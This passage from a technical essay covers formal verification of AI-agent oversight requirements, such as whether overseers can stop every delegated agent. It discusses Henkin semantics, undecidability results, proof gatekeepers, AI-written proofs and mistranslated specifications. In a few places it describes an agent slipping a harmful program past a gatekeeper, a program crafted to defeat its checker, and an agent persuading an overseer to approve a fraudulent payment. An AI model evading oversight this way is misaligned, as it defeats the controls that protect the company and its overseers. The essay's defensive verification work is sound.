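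Neither formula removes the second-order part. In the delegation formula, it is hidden in P(A). If P(A) contains every subset of A, the formula has the same truth value as the second-order original, but when A is infinite, the first-order axioms of ZF can't guarantee that P(A) contains them all.

### Henkin semantics

In 1950, Leon Henkin introduced general models, in which some sets may be missing. A general model consists of an ordinary structure and a collection G of sets, relations and functions on its objects. "There exists a set X" means that G contains a suitable set. If G contains every set, relation and function on those objects, the model is full and formulas have their standard meaning. If G may omit some of them, sets are another sort of object, "x is in X" is an ordinary relation between the two sorts, and the logic differs from first-order logic only in notation.

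To stop G from being too small, logicians add comprehension axioms, one for each formula φ:

∃X ∀x (X(x) ↔ φ(x))

The axiom puts the set of all objects that satisfy φ into G. Similar axioms cover relations. A Henkin model is a general model that satisfies these axioms and versions of the axiom of choice. Henkin proved that the second-order sentences derivable from the axioms are exactly those that hold in every Henkin model. This restores completeness, and with it the compactness theorem.

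Unintended models come back too, and no sentence can exclude them. One might try to state that G contains every set:

∀X ∃Y ∀x (X(x) ↔ Y(x))

But "for all X" also ranges only over G, so the sentence is true in every general model.

### A wrong verdict about delegation

Suppose a company has three agents, p, a and c. The payment agent p delegates to a, nobody delegates to c, and c is the only agent that nobody can stop. The company meets the requirement, with {p, a} as the witness. If G contained only the empty set and {p, a, c}, it would contain no witness, so the formula would be false and the company would get a false alarm.

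The comprehension axioms prevent this, because the formula x = p ∨ x = a defines the missing set. A similar formula can define any finite set by listing its members. A Henkin model with finitely many agents therefore contains every set of agents and gives the correct result.

With infinitely many agents, the verdict can be wrong. Take the following sentences together:

- c is the only agent that nobody can stop;
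- for each n, no chain of exactly n links leads from p to c;
- no set contains p, is closed under delegation and excludes c.

Any finite selection of these sentences is true of a company in which a long enough chain leads from p to c. By compactness, some Henkin model makes them all true. No chain leads from p to c in this model, so every agent that p can reach is stoppable. The formula is still false there. The set of agents that p can reach would be a witness, but it isn't in G, and no formula defines it.

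Missing sets cause false alarms for a ban like this one, but they can hide violations of some other requirements. Suppose a stop signal spreads from a console along communication links, and the company requires it to reach every agent. "The signal reaches y" means that y is in every set that contains the console and is closed under the links. With fewer sets in G, this condition is easier to satisfy, so an agent can count as reached even though no chain of links leads to it.

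Proofs avoid both errors because, as with LogiKEy, anything a prover derives is also true under the standard semantics. However, some requirements are true in all full models but have no proof.

Comprehension also removes some false alarms that simpler first-order axioms allow. One was the infinite tree in which the payment agent has agents below it but no direct sub-agent, so it can shut down while they keep running. Suppose the company adds the axiom that every non-empty set of agents has a member with no other member above it. The set of agents below the payment agent has no such member. Because a formula defines that set, comprehension guarantees that the axiom applies to it, so no Henkin model of the axioms contains this tree.

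### Pinning down the natural numbers

The best-known gain from second-order logic is the induction axiom:

∀X [ (X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(y + 1))) → ∀y X(y) ]

Two more axioms are that 0 is not the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. Under the standard semantics, every structure that satisfies these two axioms and the induction axiom is a copy of 0, 1, 2 and so on. This is because the set of objects that one can reach from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times contains 0 and is closed under adding 1, so by induction it contains every object in the structure.

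First-order arithmetic has to replace this axiom with infinitely many, one for each formula that could define X. They still allow the extra numbers that make endless countdowns possible. In a model with extra numbers, no formula defines the set of ordinary numbers. If one did, the induction axiom for that formula would imply that there are no extra numbers.

This matters for safety because the moments of a run are natural numbers. In a structure with extra moments after 0, 1, 2 and all the other ordinary ones, "the agent eventually shuts down" can be true because the agent shuts down at an extra moment, so somebody waiting for the shutdown would wait forever. Moving to ZF doesn't help, since ZF also has models in which the set of natural numbers contains extra ones.

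### Is the gain real?

Willard Van Orman Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing". In set theory, people have to assume explicitly that there is a set of all the objects satisfying some condition. In second-order logic, the same assumption follows from the triviality "φ if and only if φ", and Quine complained that this hides a huge commitment to the existence of sets.

Boolos (1975), in *On Second-Order Logic*, answered that second-order logic's commitment to sets is smaller than it looks. Second-order logic doesn't imply that some set has two members, because a structure may contain only one object, whereas ZF implies that there are extremely large sets. Boolos also noted that of the nineteen laws of validity in one logic textbook, all but compactness hold for second-order logic. The objects under discussion must still form a set, so the logic is unsuitable for talking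 about all sets at once. This restriction doesn't rule out talking about a company's agents, because they form a set.

Boolos later defended a form of second-order quantification that uses plurals instead of sets, which Sider's teaching handout *Boolos* describes as "ontologically innocent". The delegation formula then means that there are some agents such that the payment agent is one of them, anyone who receives work from one of them is one of them, and an overseer can stop each of them. That sentence refers only to agents. The plural reading covers quantifiers over sets but not those over relations, such as the one that matched releases with approvals. But if the structure has an object for every pair of objects, sets of the objects that represent pairs can stand in for relations.

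Stewart Shapiro's book *Foundations without foundationalism* (1991) argues at length for second-order logic. Shapiro recommends explaining its semantics in second-order set theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can then ask for the semantics of that theory, and so on without end.

Jouko Väänänen considers the issue much less important. *Second-order logic and foundations of mathematics* (2001) argues that second-order logic relies entirely on informal reasoning under the full semantics and can no longer single out structures under a weaker one. Väänänen adds in *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?* (2012) that the only possible evidence for a second-order claim about the numbers is a proof, which holds in the Henkin models as well as the real ones.

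Even under Henkin semantics, the axioms prove that any two number systems within the *same* model are isomorphic, a property Väänänen calls internal categoricity. Two auditors who accept the same sets therefore can't have different natural numbers, though two unrelated Henkin models can. Set theory has the same property, and Väänänen concludes that it is very difficult to see any real difference between the second-order and set-theoretic approaches.

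Väänänen seems right about the company's proofs, since a proof checker accepts the same ones whichever side of the argument is correct. But the company needs the formula to mean that no *finite* chain leads from p to an unstoppable agent, and it has that meaning only under the standard semantics. It would be odd to accept first-order proofs while doubting that "finite" has a definite meaning, because a proof is itself a finite list of steps.

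### Ten agents

The dispute matters little when the number of objects is known and finite. A method called grounding can then replace every quantifier with a list of cases, which produces a propositional formula. With ten agents, "for all x" becomes ten statements joined by "and". A set of agents becomes ten yes-or-no variables, one for each agent, and a binary relation becomes 100, one for each ordered pair.

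| What the quantifier ranges over | Yes-or-no variables | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| agents | – | 10 |
| sets of agents | 10 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| binary relations between agents | 100 | 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| sets of sets of agents | 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

A large number of candidates doesn't always make a check slow. Suppose agent 1 is the payment agent and delegates to 2, 2 delegates to 3, and nobody can stop 3. The delegation formula becomes

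X₁ ∧ (X₁ → X₂) ∧ (X₂ → X₃) ∧ ¬X₃

A solver derives X₂ from X₁, then X₃ from X₂, and reaches a contradiction without trying any of the 1,024 sets. With ten agents, the formula needs at most 111 such conditions: one for the payment agent, up to 100 for delegations and up to ten for unstoppable agents.

Even a third-order requirement can be manageable. A sign-off rule for ten overseers takes 1,024 true-or-false variables, one for each group that might be allowed to release a payment. To require at least three people to release a payment, the company sets 56 of these variables to false, covering the empty group, the ten single people and the 45 pairs.

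The size becomes a problem when a formula switches between "there exists" and "for all". A solver can search for one relation that works, but grounding "there exists a set X such that, for every relation R, …" means writing out 2¹⁰⁰ copies of the rest of the formula. Solvers for propositional logic with quantifiers avoid this, though the problem can still be very hard.

Grounding also fixes the number of agents, so adding an eleventh agent requires a new formula. Even ten agents can run forever, so requirements on runs also need a limit on the number of steps. With five facts and 20 steps, describing one run takes 100 variables, and describing a *set* of runs takes 2¹⁰⁰ variables.

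### From higher orders to second order

For infinite structures, the order of the logic can be reduced without listing cases. Clarkson and Schneider rely on this when they write that second-order logic should be sufficient for all hyperproperties, because higher-order logic reduces to it.

The reduction, which Jaakko Hintikka published in 1955 and Richard Montague developed further, adds a new object for each set of the old ones. Let U(x) mean that x is an old object, and let E(x, s) mean that x is a member of the set that s stands for. The main condition is

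∀X [ ∀x (X(x) → U(x)) → ∃s ∀x (X(x) ↔ E(x, s)) ]

Every set of old objects has a new object that stands for it. With ten overseers, the enlarged structure has 1,034 objects: the ten overseers and one object for each of the 1,024 sets of overseers. A sign-off rule was a set of sets and is now a set of objects, so "there exists a sign-off rule" is second-order. Repeating the step reduces fourth-order logic and beyond to second-order logic too.

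One more repetition makes the rest of the formula first-order, leaving set quantifiers only in conditions like the one above. First-order axioms can't guarantee these conditions. If the company replaces them with comprehension axioms, it gets Henkin models again.

Whether Clarkson and Schneider's remark is right depends on what counts as an object. Taken literally, it can't cover all hyperproperties, because no formula of any order expresses most of them, and the same is true of most safety properties. It does cover every hyperproperty that a higher-order formula can express, if we may add new objects. If the only objects are moments, the formula for common knowledge quantifies over sets of sets of moments. The logic with arbitrary quantifiers over sets of runs is then as hard to check as third-order arithmetic, and no second-order formula about the natural numbers can define the set of true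 third-order sentences.

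## What can be decided, and what can only be proved

Rewriting a requirement in a lower-order logic doesn't necessarily make it easier to check. The table gives the worst-case complexity of checking for the main logics discussed so far, in terms of both formula length and system size. The entries for LTL, HyperLTL and Hyper²LTL come from Frenkel and colleagues.

| Logic | Is a formula valid? | Does one given finite system satisfy it? |
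|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | exponential time with known methods | polynomial time |
| First-order logic | semi-decidable | polynomial memory |
| First-order logic, finite structures only | not semi-decidable | polynomial memory |
| Second-order logic | not semi-decidable | exponential memory |
| MSO over moments | decidable, nonelementary | decidable, nonelementary |
| LTL | polynomial memory | polynomial memory |
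| HyperLTL | not semi-decidable | decidable, nonelementary |
| Hyper²LTL | as hard as third-order arithmetic | as hard as third-order arithmetic |
| ATL, full information | exponential time | polynomial time |
| Strategy logic, full information | not semi-decidable | decidable, nonelementary |
| Standard deontic logic | polynomial memory | polynomial time |

MSO over moments is decidable even though it quantifies over sets, because its formulas describe only what a finite automaton can check. First-order logic has no set quantifiers but is undecidable, because a formula with a two-place relation can describe a grid, with the cells of a Turing machine's tape along one side and the steps of its computation along the other. First-order validity is decidable if the vocabulary has only one-place predicates, such as Stoppable, but adding the single relation D, for delegation, makes it undecidable.

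### From the halting problem to first-order logic

Church and Turing's result about first-order logic follows from the fact that no algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it ever halts. As with first-order temporal logic, one can write sentences that describe the starting position and the moves of any machine M, but moments are now objects too. Consider

(Start ∧ Moves) → ∃t Halted(t)

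If M halts, every structure that satisfies Start and Moves contains a copy of M's run up to the moment it halts, so the sentence is valid. If M never halts, its endless run is a structure in which the sentence is false. An algorithm for first-order validity would therefore solve the halting problem.

### Finite structures

Real companies are finite, but considering only finite structures makes it harder to confirm that a sentence is valid, as Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) sketches the proof, which constructs, for each machine M, a first-order sentence that is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts. If M halts, the record of its run is such a structure. If M never halts, its run has infinitely many steps, so no finite structure can contain it.

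If an algorithm could confirm every sentence that is true in all finite structures, it would confirm the negation of the sentence for M whenever M never halts. Running it alongside M would then solve the halting problem.

Refuting sentences becomes easier, though, because a program can try all structures with one object, then all with two, and so on.

| Structures considered | Can an algorithm confirm every valid sentence? | Can an algorithm refute every invalid one? |
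|---|---|---|
| all | yes | no |
| finite only | no | yes |

A search through finite delegation charts will eventually find one on which the company's policy fails to guarantee its requirement, if one exists. If the policy works on every finite chart, the search may run forever without confirming it. Similarly, a search can eventually find a finite-state system that satisfies a HyperLTL formula, if one exists, by model checking one system after another.

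Trakhtenbrot's theorem also implies that second-order logic has no complete proof system. Second-order logic can state that a structure is finite, so a first-order sentence ψ is true in every finite structure exactly when the second-order sentence "if the structure is finite, then ψ" is valid. A mechanical system that proved exactly the valid second-order sentences could therefore confirm every such ψ and no others, which Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out.

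### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved a similar limit for programs in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written, then no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has that property, unless all programs have it or none do.

The proof uses the same idea as Nayebi's argument about corrigibility. Suppose a program that runs forever without output lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. A program that first simulates a machine M and then behaves like q has the property exactly when M halts. If the program that runs forever without output has the property instead, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.

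Properties of the code itself can be easy to check. For example, a program can scan another program's code and confirm that it contains no instruction to pay, and code without such an instruction can't make a payment.

### Do these limits make AI safety unverifiable?

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can certify the safety of a general AI system infallibly, completely and tractably. Rice's and Gödel's theorems rule this out for unlimited inputs, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules it out for finite configurations.

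Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, is a first-order theory, although the paper claims that first-order logic is too weak for reasoning about a self-improving system and "does not contain PA". PA proves every sentence that is true in all its models, so the sentence that Gödel showed to be unprovable, which is true of the ordinary numbers, must be false in some model with extra numbers. The paper is right that only second-order axioms single out the natural numbers, and that any adequate set of axioms leaves some true safety claims unproved. But this incompleteness already affects first-order theories, so it isn't specific to second-order logic.

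A more serious problem is that the paper repeatedly infers "nobody can certify this system" from "no algorithm works for every system". Despite Trakhtenbrot's theorem, Ivy's creators proved a leader election protocol safe for rings of every size.

The paper's theorem about self-modification has the same limitation. It applies to a fixed rule that turns each system into its successor and makes at least one safe system unsafe. No algorithm can then determine, for every starting system, whether the next version will keep its safety property. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But suppose each version of the payment agent adds one blank line to its daily report and changes nothing else. Every version behaves differently from the last, yet a short proof by induction shows that none of them pays without approval if the first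 doesn't.

Another of the paper's theorems concerns verifiers that observe a system's behaviour on finitely many inputs. A system can behave well on those inputs and badly on all others. This is a good argument against relying on tests, but a proof is based on the code and can cover every input. The paper also argues that a supervisor capable of auditing a general AI must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor. A proof checker avoids this regress because it only has to check the steps of a proof that somebody else found.

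The claim about tractability assumes that general alignment requirements need partial fixpoint logic, in which a repeated rule may remove members of a set as well as add them. Checking such formulas can take polynomial memory, which probably means more than polynomial time. Gumbau Mezquita gives little argument for this assumption. The requirement that overseers can stop every agent down a delegation chain needs only a least fixpoint, which takes polynomial time to check.

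Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem about self-modification may not apply if designers restrict which modifications a system can make, but considers this a loss of generality. It is, because an agent that must prove each change safe has to forgo some safe changes that it can't prove safe. Whether losing them would matter to a company depends on the agent's job.

### A gatekeeper for programs

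Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, draws a more limited conclusion. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper must back each decision with finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle asks whether such evidence exists for every program that breaks a rule, and for every program that complies:

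| Rule | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | yes | no |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | no | no |
| Answer every request eventually | no | no |

Running a program for long enough exposes any forbidden action, but it doesn't always expose a leak. Finding a leak requires comparing the outputs of two runs, and one output may look shorter only because that run is slower.

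Safe programs are harder. For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and pay a fraudster if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. In Pérez-Acle's simulations, a similar program passed a test of a million steps, but that doesn't show what it does later.

Every reliable checker also fails to certify some safe program that isn't much longer than the checker. That program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A reliable checker can't certify it, so the program never performs the action and is safe.

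A time limit makes the question decidable, since the gatekeeper can run each program for the whole period. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in every case, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts.

Such programs are rare unless somebody designs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but a 128-step test missed none. These figures exclude programs whose behaviour the simulations couldn't settle. But an agent that wants to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper would not choose one at random.

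The gatekeeper can still refuse any program it can't certify, including the Goldbach program. Pérez-Acle proves that it can then meet all its obligations if some checkable list contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Proof-carrying code takes this approach by requiring each program to come with a proof of its safety. This excludes infinitely many safe programs, but engineers who write a program and its proof together can choose a design they know how to prove safe.

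### Proofs that a machine checks

Proof assistants such as Isabelle/HOL and Lean support this way of working. Their logics can quantify over sets and functions, so they can express all the requirements discussed so far. A person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small program checks each step against fixed rules. The program rejects any faulty step, so the author doesn't need to be reliable.

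The best-known example in operating systems is seL4, a small kernel that controls which programs can use which parts of a computer. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as specified. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including about nine for tools that other projects could reuse.

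In 2013, Toby Murray and colleagues built on this work to prove that seL4 enforces a form of noninterference. If a company divides its programs into partitions and configures the kernel correctly, information flows between partitions only where the company's policy allows. The central part of the proof shows that if two states of the system match in everything visible to a partition, they still match after the next step. This is an inductive invariant for two copies of the system. Because refinement can break confidentiality, the team also had to remove choices that the kernel's specification had left open.

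Murray and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the boot code and the kernel's assembly code were correct. Their proof doesn't cover timing leaks. It also wouldn't stop the payment agent from revealing through its payment dates that a client is short of cash. The agent needs access to both the client's accounts and the payment system, so the company's policy has to let information flow between them.

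### What AI has done to the price

Until recently, a proof of this size needed a team of experts for years. In 2026, AI systems wrote much larger ones in days or weeks. Most of the best-documented examples come from mathematics:

| Proof | Written by | Time | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 meets its specification | people | about 20 person-years | 200,000 |
| Feit–Thompson theorem | 15 people | 6 years | – |
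| Fermat's Last Theorem | dozens of AI agents | 11 days | 13 million |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 1,000 AI agents | 28.7 hours | about 2 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | dozens of AI agents | 24 days | 43.1 million |

*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that a Chinese-led team, with AI assistance, formalised the Feit–Thompson theorem, a result about finite groups, and three other theorems in about seven months.

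The AI company Anthropic reports that its agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* notes that a mathematician held a five-year grant to do the same work. Anthropic says the agents at first lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, but succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared graph of which statements were proved and which depended on others. Lean checked the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

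The first run used about six billion output tokens, the units of text that a language model produces. That would cost about $240,000 at the price of Anthropic's newer model, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives as $40 per million output tokens. The second run used a third as many, which would cost about $80,000. Neither estimate includes the text the models had to read. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the second run also had a head start, because its agents received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved.

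AI agents have formalised the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which about 100 mathematicians wrote over roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments, besides many minor errors. The most substantial departure concerned one published argument, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided by taking a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Readers can trust the result without reading all 43 million lines if they trust the checker and the axioms, and understand the final statement and the definitions it uses.

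Proving properties of software has also become easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project converted existing tests into formal specifications, and the AI then proved that the programs don't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and the work uncovered hundreds of bugs that testing had missed. Unlike the seL4 proof, these proofs don't depend on the compiler being correct, because they concern the compiled code. But not crashing is a much weaker requirement than full agreement with a specification or noninterference.

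### Trained models

None of these proofs shows that a trained AI model behaves safely. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line and already had a known proof, but there is no agreed formula for "the agent never deceives its overseers". *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, writing specifications and models of the system becomes the bottleneck.

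Even with a precise formula, someone has to find a reason why the model satisfies it. Engineers can design ordinary software so that such a reason exists, but a network's behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training. The largest network in Athavale and colleagues' robustness proofs had 500 neurons, while large language models have billions of these numbers. A company could verify the program that does the arithmetic with them, but this would show only that it calculates the model's answers correctly, not that the answers are harmless.

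The company can instead verify the ordinary software around the payment agent. Suppose every payment has to pass through a gateway that checks for an approval. The company can treat the agent as an unknown source of requests and prove that, for every sequence of requests, the gateway releases no payment without an approval. The proof holds however badly the training went, but it doesn't protect the company if the agent persuades an overseer to approve a fraudulent invoice.

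## Whether the formula says what people meant

A proof about the payment agent establishes the formula someone wrote, which may not match what the company wanted. The logic may be unable to express the requirement, as with first-order logic and delegation chains. The formula may state a different requirement, or it may rely on a word such as "approve", "harm" or "deceive" that nobody has defined precisely. A stronger logic helps only with the first problem.

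Suppose the company wants no payments after a stop command, and an engineer writes

G(stop → X ¬pay)

The formula G(stop → X ¬pay) forbids a payment only at the step right after a stop command. If an overseer gives a stop command at step 1 and the agent pays at step 3, the run satisfies the formula. The correct version, G(stop → X G ¬pay), adds a second "always" (G) and is also in LTL.

### How well people read and write temporal formulas

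Mistakes like this are common even among people who know LTL. For *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students and researchers over two years. Two members of the team had attended a talk whose introduction to LTL contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team first tested questions on 90 students to find ones that people get wrong, then gave a selection of these to three more groups. Participants had to describe formulas in English, write formulas for English sentences, and judge whether a run satisfies a formula.

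A follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, covered five more groups. Some of them answered questions about both ordinary LTL and a version for finite runs. The first three rows below come from the earlier study and the rest from the follow-up:

| Participants | Wrong descriptions | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students on a logic course | 23% | 47% |
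| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students from a later year of the logic course | 24% | 47% |
| 22 students on a course about finite-run LTL | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students from the next year of that course | 16% | 25% |
| 24 people from a research symposium on finite-run logics | 20% | 34% |
| 31 students who had only a textbook chapter to go on | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the same course after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

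The groups answered different questions, so one can't rank them by these figures. Within every group, though, writing formulas was harder than reading them.

In the earlier study, the most common writing mistake was to leave out an "always", as the engineer did above. Many people also misread "until". The formula log U off means that the agent keeps its log running until it shuts down, and that it does shut down. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought that such a formula can be true even if the second event never happens. Another frequent mistake was to write G(red) U ¬red for a light that stays on until it goes off. The paper calls this formula unsatisfiable, but it is true if the light is off at the start.

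Seven responses claimed that LTL couldn't express some sentence, and all seven were wrong. So an engineer who can't find a formula in a simple logic shouldn't conclude that the requirement needs a stronger logic.

The company's reviewers need to know whether every run that a rule permits is acceptable, which is harder than judging one run. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave this task to 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and comparisons of numbers to the operators of LTL. Each rule restricted how a team could move in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, whether some permitted plan would lose, or whether no plan could obey the rule.

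On average, participants answered 45% of 30 cases correctly. In half of the cases in the pool, every permitted plan won, so always choosing that answer would have scored about 50%. Participants did well on those cases, but when a rule permitted a losing plan, they usually missed it. For a safety review, this is the worse error because it lets a bad rule through. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

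Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but format had no detectable effect on their accuracy. This suggests that people struggled mainly with working out what a rule permits, rather than with reading the symbols.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports more encouraging results. People without training in logic used an interface to query an agent's behaviour in finite-run LTL. They interpreted and formulated queries well, though some had trouble with constraints. But searching an agent's recordings for a certain behaviour is easier than finding a flaw among all the runs that a rule permits.

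Experiments on richer logics are hard to find. The closest are about Z, a specification language based on set theory that lets users quantify over sets and functions. Siu and colleagues summarise a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer in which students on a verification course interpreted Z's symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. For hyperproperties, *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results* (2021) reports feedback from six experts who used a visual tool to analyse three examples. The feedback is useful for improving the tool, but six experts are too few to estimate how often people misread a HyperLTL formula.

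### Translation by language models

A company might ask a language model to write the formulas. In a survey, Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which people use to describe a planning program's actions and goals. They rate seven of their nine main claims at the lowest level of certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. The survey covers work since 2022, so these percentages are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

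For LTL, *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a specialised translator, but only 27.8% of its formulas were equivalent to the intended ones. Yet 86.2% passed three automatic checks, which tested that a formula was grammatical, that some run satisfied it, and that it wasn't trivially true. At least 58% of the formulas therefore passed despite being wrong, which means the checks missed at least four-fifths of the wrong ones. The general-purpose models in the comparison did worse, with at most 15.4% correct, but they date from 2024.

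Harder requirements also lead to more errors. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) tested several models on 1,475 formulas. The models succeeded less often as the formulas became larger or more deeply nested, and as the smallest automaton for the property grew. The length of the English text had a less consistent effect.

For proof assistants, most of the 2026 results concern mathematics. In a pilot study for *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026), 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis into Lean changed the meaning in some way. The paper illustrates the problem with the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set, such as a closed interval, attains a maximum. A correct translation contains the condition

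∃x ∀y f(y) ≤ f(x)

where x and y range over the set. Swapping the quantifiers gives ∀y ∃x f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivially true because x can be y. Lean accepts both statements as well-formed, and it will happily check a proof of the useless one.

Letting a model revise its work until Lean accepts it only partly solves this. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it and two language models from different families agreed that its meaning was right. This test matched the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases. When an agent could use Lean's feedback, Lean accepted more of its statements, but nearly half of that gain failed the test of meaning.

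A faithful translator must also preserve mistakes. *FaithformBench* (2026) makes this point about steps in mathematical arguments, and it applies to company rules too. If two rules contradict each other, their formulas should as well, so that someone can notice the conflict.

Models are better at spotting a wrong translation than these figures might suggest. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements, some of them deliberately wrong. Their tool uses two models. One describes the formal statement in plain English without seeing the requirement, and the other compares this description with the requirement. The scores below average the percentage of correct statements accepted and the percentage of wrong ones rejected:

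| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Two models, as described | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

A stronger model scored between 91.4 and 94.8 without any help, so the two-step method may matter less as models improve. The test was also fairly easy in places. In Isabelle, 92% of the wrong statements were negations of the right ones, and all the examples were short.

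Hiding the requirement from the describer seems to help. The tool caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the wrong statements when the describer could see the requirement, presumably because a model that has been shown the intended meaning tends to read it into the statement. Seeing the code can also mislead a model. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) has a category for specifications that follow a faulty program's behaviour and therefore pass verification. Its method first has the model describe what the program should do, based on the requirement alone. The company could take the same precaution by having somebody write the payment agent's rules before looking at its software.

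### Three flawed drafts

People can test a formula without relying on anyone's reading of it. Take the requirement that an overseer can stop the payment agent p and every agent down its delegation chain. Let Closed(X) abbreviate ∀y∀z ((X(y) ∧ D(y, z)) → X(z)), the condition that X is closed under delegation. The correct formula is

∃X [ X(p) ∧ Closed(X) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → Stoppable(y)) ]

Suppose an engineer's first draft leaves out X(p):

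∃X [ Closed(X) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → Stoppable(y)) ]

It looks reasonable, but it is true of every company, because the empty set meets both conditions. An engineer can expose this with a vacuity test, which replaces part of the formula with "false" and checks whether the result changes. Here, replacing Stoppable(y) with "false" changes nothing, so the draft doesn't depend on whether anybody can stop anything. Amster and colleagues mention vacuity tests as an older way to address the concern behind their tool. The tests also catch rules that are true only because of the system being checked, such as G(stop → X G ¬pay), which is true of any simulation in which nobody gives a stop command.

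In the second draft, the engineer restores X(p) but writes the delegation clause backwards:

∃X [ X(p) ∧ ∀y∀z ((X(z) ∧ D(y, z)) → X(y)) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → Stoppable(y)) ]

This covers the agents that delegate *to* p. It passes the vacuity test, since replacing Stoppable(y) with "false" now makes the formula false. The engineer therefore tries to prove something that ought to follow from the requirement, namely that overseers can stop p's direct sub-agents:

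∀y (D(p, y) → Stoppable(y))

The proof fails, and Nitpick, a tool in Isabelle/HOL that searches for small structures in which a claim is false, can find a counterexample. It is a chart with two agents, p and a, in which p delegates to a and overseers can stop p but not a. On this chart, the set {p} satisfies the draft, but the expected consequence is false.

The third draft comes from a different way of defining the chain. An agent is down the chain from p if it belongs to every closed set that contains p. The engineer puts "for every set" at the front of the whole formula:

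∀X [ (X(p) ∧ Closed(X)) → ∀y (X(y) → Stoppable(y)) ]

The draft now implies both expected consequences, that overseers can stop p and that they can stop its direct sub-agents. But the set of *all* agents contains p and is closed under delegation, so the draft requires overseers to be able to stop every agent in the company. Proving that the draft implies more consequences of the requirement won't reveal this, because a formula that is too strong implies all of them. The engineer needs to test the draft on an example that the company would accept. On a chart where overseers can stop every agent except c, which is unrelated to p, the requirement is met but the draft is false.

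| Test | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still true if Stoppable(y) becomes "false"? | yes | no | no | no |
| Implies that overseers can stop p? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Implies that they can stop p's direct sub-agents? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Accepts the chart with the unrelated agent c? | yes | yes | no | yes |

Passing all four tests doesn't prove a formula correct. The first-order formula that covers only p and its direct sub-agents also passes them. A chart with a chain of two links reveals its error, but a formula that covers chains of up to five links would pass until somebody tested a chain of six. Nitpick has a similar limit, since it searches for counterexamples only up to a certain size and may miss a larger one.

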